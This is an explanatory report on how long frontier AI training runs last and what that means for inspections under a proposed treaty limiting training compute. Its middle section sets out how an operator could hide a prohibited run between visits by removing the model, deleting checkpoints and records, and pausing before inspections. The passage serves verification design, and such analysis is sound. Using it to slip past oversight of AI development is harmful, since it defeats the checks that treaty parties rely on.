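# Training run durations and treaty inspection intervals

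## Training runs, compute limits and inspections

An international agreement to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) would need a way for each party to check on the others. One method, familiar from arms control, is to send inspectors to a site periodically to compare what they find with what the owner has declared. For AI, inspectors would visit data centers, which house thousands of computer chips, and look for training runs, the computations that produce AI models. Once a run ends, the operator can carry the finished model away on a disk and put the chips back to ordinary work. Whether periodic visits can catch a forbidden run therefore depends on how long runs last, how quickly an operator can remove the traces, and how often inspectors come.

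### What happens in a training run

The model behind a chatbot consists of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to calculate an output from an input. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Before training, the weights are random and the output is nonsense. During training, the chips process a batch of data, usually text split into short pieces called tokens. For each position in the text, they calculate the model's prediction of the next token, compare it with the actual next token, and work out whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error. They then adjust the weights and move on to the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle many thousands of times.

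Developers train models on accelerators, which are chips specialized for the arithmetic involved. A single chip would need decades for a large run, so developers link thousands of them into a cluster. Each chip handles a share of the batch or a part of the model, and the chips exchange results in every training cycle, so the cables between them must carry a lot of data.

Training software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the partly trained model. Hardware in big clusters fails often, and a recent checkpoint limits how much work the developer loses. An operator can also use a checkpoint to stop a run and resume it weeks later, or in another building. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on one drive. A checkpoint with everything needed to resume training is several times larger.

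Most models go through more than one stage of training. In pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. Post-training includes all later training. Developers may train the model further on chosen examples, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and developers score the attempts and strengthen whatever led to good scores.

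Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. It uses the same accelerators as training, often in the same buildings. This makes violations hard for inspectors to identify, because ten thousand busy accelerators may only be answering customers' questions, whereas a missile in a silo that should be empty is a violation in itself.

The size of a training run is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with decimals. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹² = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The run's duration is that total divided by the cluster's speed, which is the number of chips times the peak speed of each chip times the utilization, the share of peak speed that the run achieves.

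### Why proposals limit computing power

The most detailed draft of a treaty on AI training is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organization that wants to halt progress toward AI far beyond human ability. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what trained systems can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, and testing it afterwards is too late if the rule is meant to prevent its creation. The draft therefore limits the computation used in training. Developers can estimate this beforehand, and in recent years more computation has generally produced more capable models.

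There are also practical reasons to limit compute. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI* that the most capable models need huge amounts of computation, and the amount has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Hardware on that scale is easier to find than data or algorithms. Chips can be counted, and states can withhold them, while anyone can copy an algorithm. TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, so a workable scheme needs the cooperation of relatively few firms.

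Computation is still an imperfect measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that pace, two years from now a run of about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP would achieve what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP achieves today. To address this, they propose restrictions on research into better training methods and a procedure for changing the limits. Lowering a limit would complicate inspections, however, because the smallest forbidden run would also be shorter. If the limit fell from 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP, that run would take about a ninth of the time on the same chips.

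### What counts as a prohibited run

MIRI's draft lets developers train without oversight up to 10²² FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, they must report the run before it starts, give inspectors access to the code and data, and wait for written approval from US and Chinese inspectors who are on site. The draft bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. For post-training, which includes any further training of models that predate the agreement, the ban begins at 10²³ FLOP. A technical body could authorize exceptions to these limits, for example for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

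Developers already exceed these limits. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Whether a run is lawful also depends on the approval procedure. In another version of MIRI's clause on training, *Article IV*, 30 days without a reply from the inspectorate count as approval, unless it gives notice that it needs longer. A run of 10²³ FLOP that starts after 30 days with no reply or notice would be lawful under that version but would violate the other.

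The UN board describes a much looser scheme, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out computing power would check for the notification before granting access. At first the scheme would apply only to large runs, to spare smaller organizations. Such a rule would allow a run of any size as long as the developer announced it beforehand. The board gives no figure for "large". For comparison, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at roughly 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit.

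The compute threshold largely determines how long a violator must avoid detection. Scher and colleagues base their calculations on the Nvidia H100, a chip commonly used as a unit of computing power. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster their draft allows outside monitored facilities, would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, using 8-bit numbers at half their peak speed. The other durations below are scaled from these figures, on the optimistic assumption that 1,000 chips work together as efficiently as 16.

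| Size of run (FLOP) | What it marks | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | Reporting and approval begin in MIRI's draft | 7.3 days | 3 hours |
| 10²³ | MIRI's ban on post-training | 73 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's general ban | 2 years | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | Roughly the largest runs of 2024 | 20 years | 4 months |

Lower compute limits are harder to enforce through inspections because training runs can reach them sooner. An operator with 1,000 H100s would have to hide a run of 10²⁵ FLOP for four months, but could reach MIRI's limit for post-training in little more than a day. Frontier developers have far larger clusters, and their run times depend on much besides the number of chips.

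No treaty that limits AI training is in force, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the treaty they propose does not yet exist. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The plans for the dialogue included sharing testing methods (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). As reported, neither the channel nor the dialogue would limit training or admit inspectors to data centers. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) judge in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification arrangements both countries could accept still need research, testing and work with public authorities and industry.

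### Kinds of inspection

According to Wasil and colleagues, an inspectorate would look for data centers that break the agreed rules, including undeclared ones, and for forbidden training inside known data centers. Satellite images, customs records, data on power use and whistleblowers can help without the suspected state's consent, but on-site inspections require it. At a known site, the most important feature of an inspection is how much warning the operator gets.

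Both sides know the date of a scheduled visit well in advance. Such a visit works for checking the number of chips against a declaration, since an operator cannot easily replace thousands of missing accelerators beforehand. It works less well for checking what the chips do, because the operator can plan their use around the visit.

For a short-notice visit the inspectorate announces itself only days or hours before. Even a visit with no formal notice may give some warning, since foreign inspectors have to travel. MIRI's draft suggests, as one possible standard, that inspectors be able to reach any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. (An H100-equivalent is a unit that expresses other chips' computing power as a number of H100s.)

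Visits on suspicion, which treaties often call challenge inspections, respond to specific evidence such as a whistleblower's report. Their frequency depends on how often such evidence turns up, so they cannot guarantee that anyone inspects a given building in a given month. They also need a political decision. In MIRI's draft, an executive council whose first members are the United States and China must approve them.

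Continuous monitoring removes the gaps between visits. Inspectors work at the site permanently, or cameras and other instruments record activity there without interruption. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. Scher and colleagues propose continuous verification at every declared cluster above their size limit.

How often inspectors visit does not determine how much past activity they can detect. Wasil and colleagues expect that data center inspections could detect unauthorized training only if the chips log their activity in some form. If the operator cannot falsify the logs, one visit could cover the whole period since the previous one. Without such logs, inspectors can see only what the chips are doing that day and any files or paperwork the operator has not removed.

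### From one visit to the next

An operator might be able to start a forbidden run after the inspectors leave, finish it, and make the site look normal before they come back. Suppose inspectors come every 90 days, and an operator with 1,000 H100s wants to exceed MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and needs three days to clean up. The 90 days and the three days are invented for the example.

| Day | Event |
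|---|---|
| 0 | Inspectors complete a scheduled visit and leave |
| 1 | The operator starts the forbidden run |
| 13 | The run ends |
| 16 | The model is off the site, the checkpoints and records are gone, and the chips are back at inference |
| 90 | Inspectors return and find a data center that serves customers |

The run time is day 1 to day 13, the cleanup time is the next three days, and the inspection interval is the 90 days between visits. In this case the operator finishes more than ten weeks before the next visit. Inspectors who arrived unannounced on day 8 would find the run in progress. If they had to give four days' notice, they would announce the visit on day 4, and the operator could save a checkpoint, stop the run and finish the three-day cleanup a day before they arrived.

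A larger run, of 10²⁵ FLOP, would take the same chips about four months, so the visit on day 90 would fall during the run. The operator would have to pause the run before the visit, hide the checkpoint, and resume after the inspectors left. The operator would also lose some days of computing and have to clean up a second time.

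## How long frontier training runs last

Developers of the largest AI models rarely publish how long training took. Most documented and estimated durations fall between seven weeks and three and a half months. Duration depends on the number of chips as well as the size of the run, so a treaty violator with a bigger cluster could finish a run of the same size much sooner.

### Calculating a run's duration

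For a run of F FLOP on n chips, each with a peak speed of r FLOP per second and a utilization of u, the run time is

T = F / (n × r × u)

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a good test of the formula because Meta published most of the inputs. According to Meta's technical report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), pretraining had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and used up to 16,384 H100s. Utilization was 38 to 43 percent depending on the stage, and 41 percent for ordinary training on all the chips. Nvidia puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, the format that Meta's percentages refer to. This gives

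T = 3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41) ≈ 5.7 million seconds, or 66 days

The real run took longer, partly because the chips were not always working. Over 54 days of the run, Meta counted 466 interruptions, more than eight a day. Of these, 419 were unexpected, mostly because of faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and only three required significant work by staff. Meta says over 90 percent of the elapsed time went into useful training, which raises the estimate to at most 74 days.

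Two other figures are somewhat higher. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites 30.84 million chip-hours, which is 78 days on 16,384 chips. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, lists 89 days. Both could be right, because Meta used only 8,192 chips for one stage, and about three weeks at that size would explain the difference. The simple formula is 15 to 26 percent too low here. An inspectorate that used it would need to allow for downtime and for stages on fewer chips.

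The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. Dividing by the number of chips gives 1,301 hours, or 54 days. Extending the length of text the model can handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, or 2.4 days. With post-training, the total comes to 57 days.

The same figures give the chips' actual speed. V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Each chip averaged about 340 trillion FLOP per second, which is 35 percent of its 16-bit peak but 17 percent of its 8-bit peak, since the 8-bit peak is twice as high. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, so a utilization figure is hard to interpret without the number format.

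MIRI assumes that each H100 runs at half its 8-bit peak, or about 990 trillion FLOP per second. Meta got about 405 trillion. At Meta's speed, 1,000 H100s would take 29 days to reach the draft treaty's general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 12 days at MIRI's assumed speed. MIRI's assumption is sensible for a treaty that has to allow for a very efficient violator, but neither Meta nor DeepSeek came close to that speed.

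Newer chips do not necessarily bring a run closer to its theoretical speed. Beam, a model from late 2026, was trained on Nvidia's B300, which has a 16-bit peak of 2,250 trillion FLOP per second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21 percent in steady operation and 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. At 18 percent, each B300 did about 405 trillion useful FLOP per second, the same as Meta's H100s while they were running. Beam uses only some of its weights for each token, and such models are harder to run efficiently than Llama, which uses all of them.

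### Documented and estimated durations

*What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, treats compute, duration and hardware as separate items, and a developer can disclose one without the others. Outsiders can work out a missing duration if they know the run's total compute, the number and type of chips, and the utilization. Many durations are therefore estimates.

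| Model | Year | Size (FLOP) | Days | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 95 | Estimated, Epoch AI |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 100 | Estimated, Epoch AI |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 78–89 | Reported chip-hours; Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 57 | Disclosed chip-hours and chips |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 90 | Estimated, Epoch AI |
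| EXAONE 4.0 (32B) | 2025 | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 133 | Estimated, Epoch AI |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | about 51 | Calculated from estimated chip-hours |
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | about 90 | Developers' estimate |

The figure for Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the least certain. Epoch AI estimates that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what is known about Grok 3 and on vague public statements about how much xAI scaled up. xAI's page *Our gigafactory of compute* describes a cluster of 200,000 chips. Training would have taken 51 days if all of them had worked on Grok 4 throughout, or 103 days with half of them. Epoch AI also estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which made it the largest known in 2026. Together, the two estimates imply 565 trillion FLOP per second from each chip, far more than Meta achieved. Either xAI relied heavily on 8-bit numbers or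 at least one of the estimates is inaccurate.

Chip-hours can understate how long a training run takes, as they do for Apertus, an open Swiss model. *Apertus* (2025) puts the main run at about 6 million chip-hours, which would be 61 days on 4,096 chips. That count excludes failures, downtime and early performance problems. The developers estimate that repeating the run would take about 90 days with overheads, even with the system already set up.

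The sizes of two large Chinese models from 2026 can be used to estimate training time per trillion tokens, but not the total length of a run. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model whose largest version uses 49 billion weights per token. Training it on DeepSeek-V3's cluster, at V3's speed, would take 4.9 days per trillion tokens. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights per token, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, and would take about 10 days per trillion on the same cluster at the same speed. Both developers may well have used bigger clusters, so actual training could have been several times faster.

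Small models can take longer to train than large ones. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of models trained on a new public supercomputer in Spain. Pretraining took 36 days for the 2-billion-weight model and 49 days for the 7-billion-weight model. The developers expected the 40-billion-weight model, which was still in training, to take about 215 days. Hardware failures lengthened these runs, and once other users had access to the machine, each restarted job had to queue for free chips.

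Training runs of similar size can differ greatly in duration. In Epoch AI's database, Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 180 days, while ByteDance's MegaScale run took 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 21 days. Both were about four times MIRI's limit. An inspectorate that based its schedule on Falcon might visit twice a year and miss a run like ByteDance's. Clusters have also grown a great deal since then. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, put the capacity of the largest data center at more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month.

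### Are runs getting longer?

Epoch AI analyzed estimated run times for 38 frontier language models released since 2020, defining frontier models as those among the five largest by training compute when they came out. It fitted a line to the logarithm of run time against publication date and found that run times grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90 percent confidence interval 1.3 to 1.5), doubling about every two years. Among notable AI models of all kinds since 2010, it found slower growth, by a factor of 1.2 a year.

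The growth is hard to see in the largest runs after GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 after an estimated 95 days of training. If durations had kept growing 1.4 times a year, a comparable run for a model released in February 2025 would have taken about 180 days, but Grok 3 took 90. Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B also took about 90 or 100 days. Much of the increase came earlier, between GPT-3, which took 15 days in 2020, and GPT-4. These models are too few, and some of their durations too uncertain, to refute a trend fitted to 38 models, but they are a reason not to assume that runs will soon last most of a year.

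Longer runs also account for a small part of the recent growth in training compute, most of which has come from using more and faster chips. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If run times grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, the number of chips multiplied by the useful speed of each must have grown by a factor of about 3.6 a year.

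### Why a very long run may not pay

In *The longest training run*, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) argue on economic grounds that runs cannot keep getting longer. They consider a developer with a fixed budget who wants the best possible model by a certain date. The developer can buy chips now and train for a long time, or wait for better chips and train for less time.

Suppose that the computation a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g per year. Chips bought at time S then provide computation in proportion to e^(gS) for every day they run. If the deadline is D, the total is proportional to

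e^(gS) × (D − S)

Waiting one more day to start improves the chips by a fraction g/365 but shortens the remaining training time, D − S, by one day. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the fractional gain is larger than the fractional loss. The two are equal when D − S is 1/g years, which is therefore the best run length. Any steady improvement that a developer can use only by starting later has the same effect, so better training methods also shorten the best run.

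Epoch AI later updated the rates, estimating that each year chips deliver 1.35 times as much computation per dollar and better methods cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three. Converted to continuous rates, these are 0.30 and 1.10, which add up to 1.40. The best length is therefore 1/1.40 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because the estimated rate of progress in methods ranges from twofold to sixfold a year. If run times kept growing by a factor of 1.4 a year, they would reach that length around May 2027, with a range from August 2025 to September 2029.

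A developer with a reason to train for a year could exceed this limit and lose very little. At the same rates, and counting the benefit of better methods, a one-year run would still achieve 94 percent of what the best run does. A three-month run would achieve 67 percent and a two-year run 46 percent.

Growing budgets also affect the best length for a training run. A developer who had to buy every chip at the start would have a strong incentive to wait for more money. Epoch AI leaves this incentive out of its main estimate because developers can add chips during a run. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a calculation for a developer who can add chips but must keep the method chosen at the start. With their original, slower rates of progress, the best length fell from 1.2 years to 10.2 months. When a cluster grows during a run, the early months contribute little, so the developer loses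 less by skipping them and starting later with a better method. With the updated rates for chips and methods and the 2022 rate for budgets, the same equation gives about 6.6 months.

### Do developers plan this way?

Critics tested the 2022 model against data on past runs and found that developers did not seem to make the trade-off it describes. In a set of 95 runs, the chips averaged about two and a half years old, so developers were not timing their runs to get the best hardware. Within a given year, longer runs did not generally use worse chips, although the model predicts that they would. New generations of chips arrive every one to two years, and most runs are too short for a delay of a few weeks to make any difference. Developers also reuse their chips for other work after a run, whereas the model charges the whole purchase to a single run.

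The critics still concluded that the model gave reasonable upper limits, though they thought it was a poor description of how developers decide. The longest run in their data took six months, within every version of the limit except the shortest, which was 5.4 months at the time.

A researcher at Epoch largely accepted this in reply. In practice, developers mostly weigh further improvement of the model against the attention and market share they lose by releasing it later. But the researcher still expected a limit of about a year to roughly hold, as long as chips and methods kept improving at their recent pace. Sevilla and colleagues had already argued that the limit matters even if developers don't calculate the best length, because those who train for much too long or too short a time will fall behind competitors. This argument is more convincing for very long runs than for small differences,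 because a developer loses little by missing the best length by a few months.

### The limit for a covert developer

A treaty could weaken the limit by slowing the progress that causes it. MIRI's draft would do this by restricting research into training methods. If methods stopped improving and chips kept improving by 1.35 times a year, the best run length would rise from 8.6 months to 1/0.30 = 3.3 years. If both rates fell by half, it would be about 17 months. If neither chips nor methods improved, a developer would gain nothing by waiting, and the argument would set no limit.

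Slower progress would therefore make small clusters more useful to a patient violator. At the speed Meta achieved, about 110 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 8.6 months, and 24 could reach it in 3.3 years. Both clusters would exceed the 16 H100s that MIRI's draft allows outside monitored facilities, but 24 chips are easier to hide than 110.

The model also fits a covert developer badly in other ways. A state that diverts chips from its existing data centers does not have to decide when to buy them. It is more like a company that rents chips, and Sevilla and colleagues expect such a company to wait and then train briefly on a very large number of chips. A violator also has a reason to hurry that ordinary developers lack, since a longer run gives inspectors more chances to find it.

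The 8.6-month figure is an estimate of the longest training run worth doing. Periodic inspections are most likely to miss short runs, so an inspectorate should not treat 8.6 months as the time it has to catch a violator.

### Experiments before the run and post-training after it

The run times given so far mostly cover pretraining of the final model. Before that, developers also need time to choose a design and test the data. DeepSeek's chip-hours exclude this earlier research, so V3 took longer than 57 days to develop.

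Much of the preparation could be legal under a compute limit. To choose the size of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta trained a series of small models with between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP each. None of these runs would exceed the oversight threshold in MIRI's draft, so a developer could do them openly and hide only the large one. If inspectors saw many such experiments, they might suspect that a larger run was coming, but ordinary research on small models would look much the same.

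A violator might also need fewer experiments than the developers it copies. In theory, companies that follow others can use a larger share of their research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI examined this using documents that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, published when they went public in January 2026. Only MiniMax fitted the pattern, and Epoch's researchers considered the evidence inconclusive.

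Post-training used to add very little time. For DeepSeek-V3 it took 5,000 chip-hours, about two and a half hours on the full cluster. At pretraining speed, that is roughly 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is below even the level at which MIRI's draft requires reports. However, the 5,000 chip-hours do not include the training of R1, another DeepSeek model, from which DeepSeek transferred some reasoning ability to V3.

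Reinforcement learning has since made post-training much larger. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning for its reasoning model o3 as for o1, the model before it. The duration of this stage is harder to calculate because the model has to produce attempts at tasks before the developer can train on them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* notes that the speed of post-training depends partly on the supply of finished attempts. If attempts arrive slowly, the training chips sit idle, and using a pretraining utilization in the formula underestimates the duration.

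A violator could do pretraining and post-training months apart and at different sites. It could also skip pretraining by starting from a model that predates the treaty, and would then have to hide only the post-training. At Meta's speed, 1,000 H100s would reach MIRI's limit for post-training in about three days.

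## How more chips and better methods shorten a run

Run time is the compute threshold divided by the available computing power, so an operator with ten times as many chips can pass the same threshold in roughly a tenth of the time. Better training methods also shorten a run, because they reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model. The largest sites have been growing by a factor of about three a year, and training methods have been improving at about the same rate, on a mid-range estimate. By late 2026 the largest sites had enough chips to pass MIRI's general limit of 10²⁴ FLOP within a few hours.

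### Thresholds and cluster sizes

The table applies the run-time formula to three sizes of run. The smallest is MIRI's limit. The next is 10²⁶ FLOP. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first known model to exceed that size, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The largest, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is about the size of Grok 4's training run. All the times assume 40 percent utilization.

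| Size of run (FLOP) | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2.9 days | 7 hours | 42 minutes |
| 10²⁶ | 9.6 months | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 years | 4.8 months | 15 days |

The 40 percent refers to the 16-bit peak, so each chip does about 400 trillion useful FLOP per second, close to what Meta achieved. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, most frontier runs now appear to use 8-bit numbers, and an operator that reached 40 percent of the 8-bit peak would need half the time. However, the table leaves out downtime and assumes that a million chips work together as efficiently as 10,000. That assumption fails for some of the shortest runs.

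### The largest sites in late 2026

Epoch AI estimates the capacity of 99 AI data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table lists the five largest in late November 2026 and, for comparison, a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The times again assume 40 percent utilization and that every chip works on one run.

| Site | Owner | H100-equivalents | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
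|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 10 days |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 14 days |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818,000 | 18 days |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770,000 | 19 days |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769,000 | 19 days |
| Horinger | Huawei | 81,000 | 6 months |

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Huawei site will have 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei already had about 130,000 in January 2026. Chinese sites are much smaller than the largest American ones, but this makes little difference at MIRI's limit, because Horinger could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about nine hours.

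Epoch AI finds that the record computing capacity for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year. A run of fixed size on the largest site therefore takes less than a third as long as it would have a year earlier. Forecasts for individual sites are less dependable than the overall trend. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that the projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, fell from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million in a single revision at the end of October 2026.

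An operator may not be able to use a whole site for one run. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same owner or operator as one data center, whether or not they are networked together. Different companies may share the chips, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), and several jobs can run in parallel. Colossus 2, for example, has three users. The power estimates are also approximate, falling within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

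Developers also need most of their chips for other things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total at about 1.74 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. That year, the company split its computing about equally between serving customers and R&D. In 2024, most of the R&D share went to experiments rather than final training runs. Customers would notice if a company moved a million chips from serving them to a secret run.

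At MIRI's limit, however, a violator could finish the run in three days with only ten thousand chips. That is 0.7 percent of the chips in Colossus 2, and an operator could take that many from a large site with little effect on its service.

### The shortest possible run

More chips can divide the work within a training cycle, or step, but the steps must run one after another because each starts with the weights that the previous one adjusted. Within each step, the model calculates in a series of layers, which must also run in order because each needs the output of the one before it. Every calculation and every exchange of results between chips takes at least a few millionths of a second, however many chips there are.

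From these facts, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, derive a lower bound on the run time:

T ≥ 80 × N × L × t / b

N is the number of weights (the model's parameters), L is the number of layers, and b is the number of tokens in a batch. The latency, t, is the minimum time that one calculation and its exchange of results can take.

The 80 in the formula is 4 × 20. In each step, every layer requires four large multiplications in sequence, two to make the prediction and two to work out how to adjust the weights, so a step takes at least 4 × L × t. The number of steps is the number of training tokens divided by b. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume 20 tokens per weight, a widely used estimate of the most efficient ratio, so there are 20 × N / b steps. Multiplying the minimum time per step by the number of steps gives the formula.

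A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP trains a model of about 2.0 trillion weights on about 41 trillion tokens. This assumes six FLOP per weight per token and 20 tokens per weight, so a model with N weights takes 120 × N² FLOP to train. The paper's typical values are 100 layers, a batch of 4 million tokens and a latency of 9 microseconds. About half of that latency is the shortest time the two researchers measured for a multiplication on an Nvidia A100, the chip before the H100, and the rest allows for the network.

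- Number of steps: 41 trillion / 4 million ≈ 10.2 million
- Shortest time per step: 4 × 100 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds
- Shortest run: 10.2 million × 3.6 milliseconds ≈ 36,700 seconds, or about 10 hours

An operator would need about 34 million H100s at 40 percent utilization to finish the run in 10 hours. Colossus 2 has the equivalent of 1.5 million. For the largest runs, the supply of chips is therefore a much tighter constraint than the floor, and will be for some years. If the trends in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) continue, the leading system in 2030 will have a peak 16-bit performance of 2 × 10²² FLOP per second, equal to about 20 million H100s. At 40 percent utilization, that system would finish the run in 17 hours.

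The floor is proportional to the square root of the number of FLOP, so it is lower for smaller runs. For 10²⁴ FLOP it is 27 minutes, which is too short to be of any use to an inspectorate. Reaching that floor would take about 1.5 million H100s, roughly the size of Colossus 2.

The 10-hour floor is also approximate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that their estimates of the largest possible run could be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, which corresponds to a factor of 3 to 10 in time. Developers often use more than 20 tokens per weight, and using four times as many tokens per weight with the same total computation would double the floor to 20 hours. Faster hardware would lower the floor. A tenfold cut in latency would bring it down to an hour, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that cut about the most that anything like current technology could provide.

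### When extra chips start to help less

Extra chips become less useful long before a run reaches the floor. As an operator spreads the same batch and model over more chips, each chip has less to calculate but still has to exchange a lot of data with the others. Eventually each chip spends much of its time waiting for data. Adding chips still shortens the run at that point, but doubling their number cuts the time by less than half.

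Erdil and Schneider-Joseph place this point where utilization falls below 80 percent of what a single chip can sustain. For a three-month run on H100s, they find that it comes at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The size at which it comes grows with the square of the duration, so for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ the corresponding duration is

90 days × √(5 × 10²⁶ / 2 × 10²⁸) ≈ 14 days

This is more than 30 times the 10-hour floor. A million H100s would finish the largest known run in 15 days, so a cluster of that size is just about efficient for that run but too big for smaller ones. Efficiency drops at about 6.4 days (roughly 460,000 H100s) for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and at about 15 hours (roughly 46,000 H100s) for one of 10²⁴ FLOP.

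Beyond that point, the paper suggests that utilization typically falls with the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Doubling the chips would then make the run 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast. A million H100s would need nearly four days for 10²⁶ FLOP instead of the 2.9 days in the table, and up to two hours for 10²⁴ instead of 42 minutes. These corrections are rough, but they show that slower data exchange would not give inspectors much more time.

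Newer equipment also reduces the problem. In the H100 systems the paper models, the fastest connections join groups of eight chips, whereas in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 they join 72. If the fast connections extended across many servers, latency would become the main constraint, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could be shortened to about 30 hours and stay efficient.

### How large a batch can usefully be

Both limits depend heavily on the batch size. With a larger batch, the same data takes fewer steps, and each step contains more work to divide among the chips. A developer cannot enlarge the batch indefinitely, though, because each batch is used to estimate which way to adjust the weights, and once that estimate is good enough, more data in the same step adds little.

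A formula from earlier research, which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use, describes the improvement from one step as

improvement = maximum improvement / (1 + B / b)

b is the batch size and B is the critical batch size. If b is much smaller than B, doubling the batch nearly doubles the improvement from each step. At b = B, each step achieves half the maximum improvement. Tripling the batch from there raises it to three quarters, so the run needs a third fewer steps but twice as much total computation. A commercial developer would rarely accept that, but a treaty violator with plenty of chips and little time might.

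The critical batch size grows as the model improves, but researchers disagree about how fast. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's main results assume that it grows with the sixth root of training compute. In 2024, DeepSeek's researchers reported growth closer to the cube root. With the faster growth, a three-month run on H100s becomes inefficient at 3 × 10³³ FLOP instead of 2 × 10²⁸. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more data than is efficient for their size.

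DeepSeek-V3, which came out shortly after the paper, suggests that a batch size of 4 million tokens is too low for a large recent model. Its developers used batches of about 63 million tokens for most of pretraining. With that batch size and the paper's other values, the floor for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be about 40 minutes. V3 uses only some of its weights for each token, which may allow larger batches than some other models can use. V3's own run was far above the floor. Its steps took about 20 seconds each because it trained on only 2,048 chips.

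### The same capability with less computation

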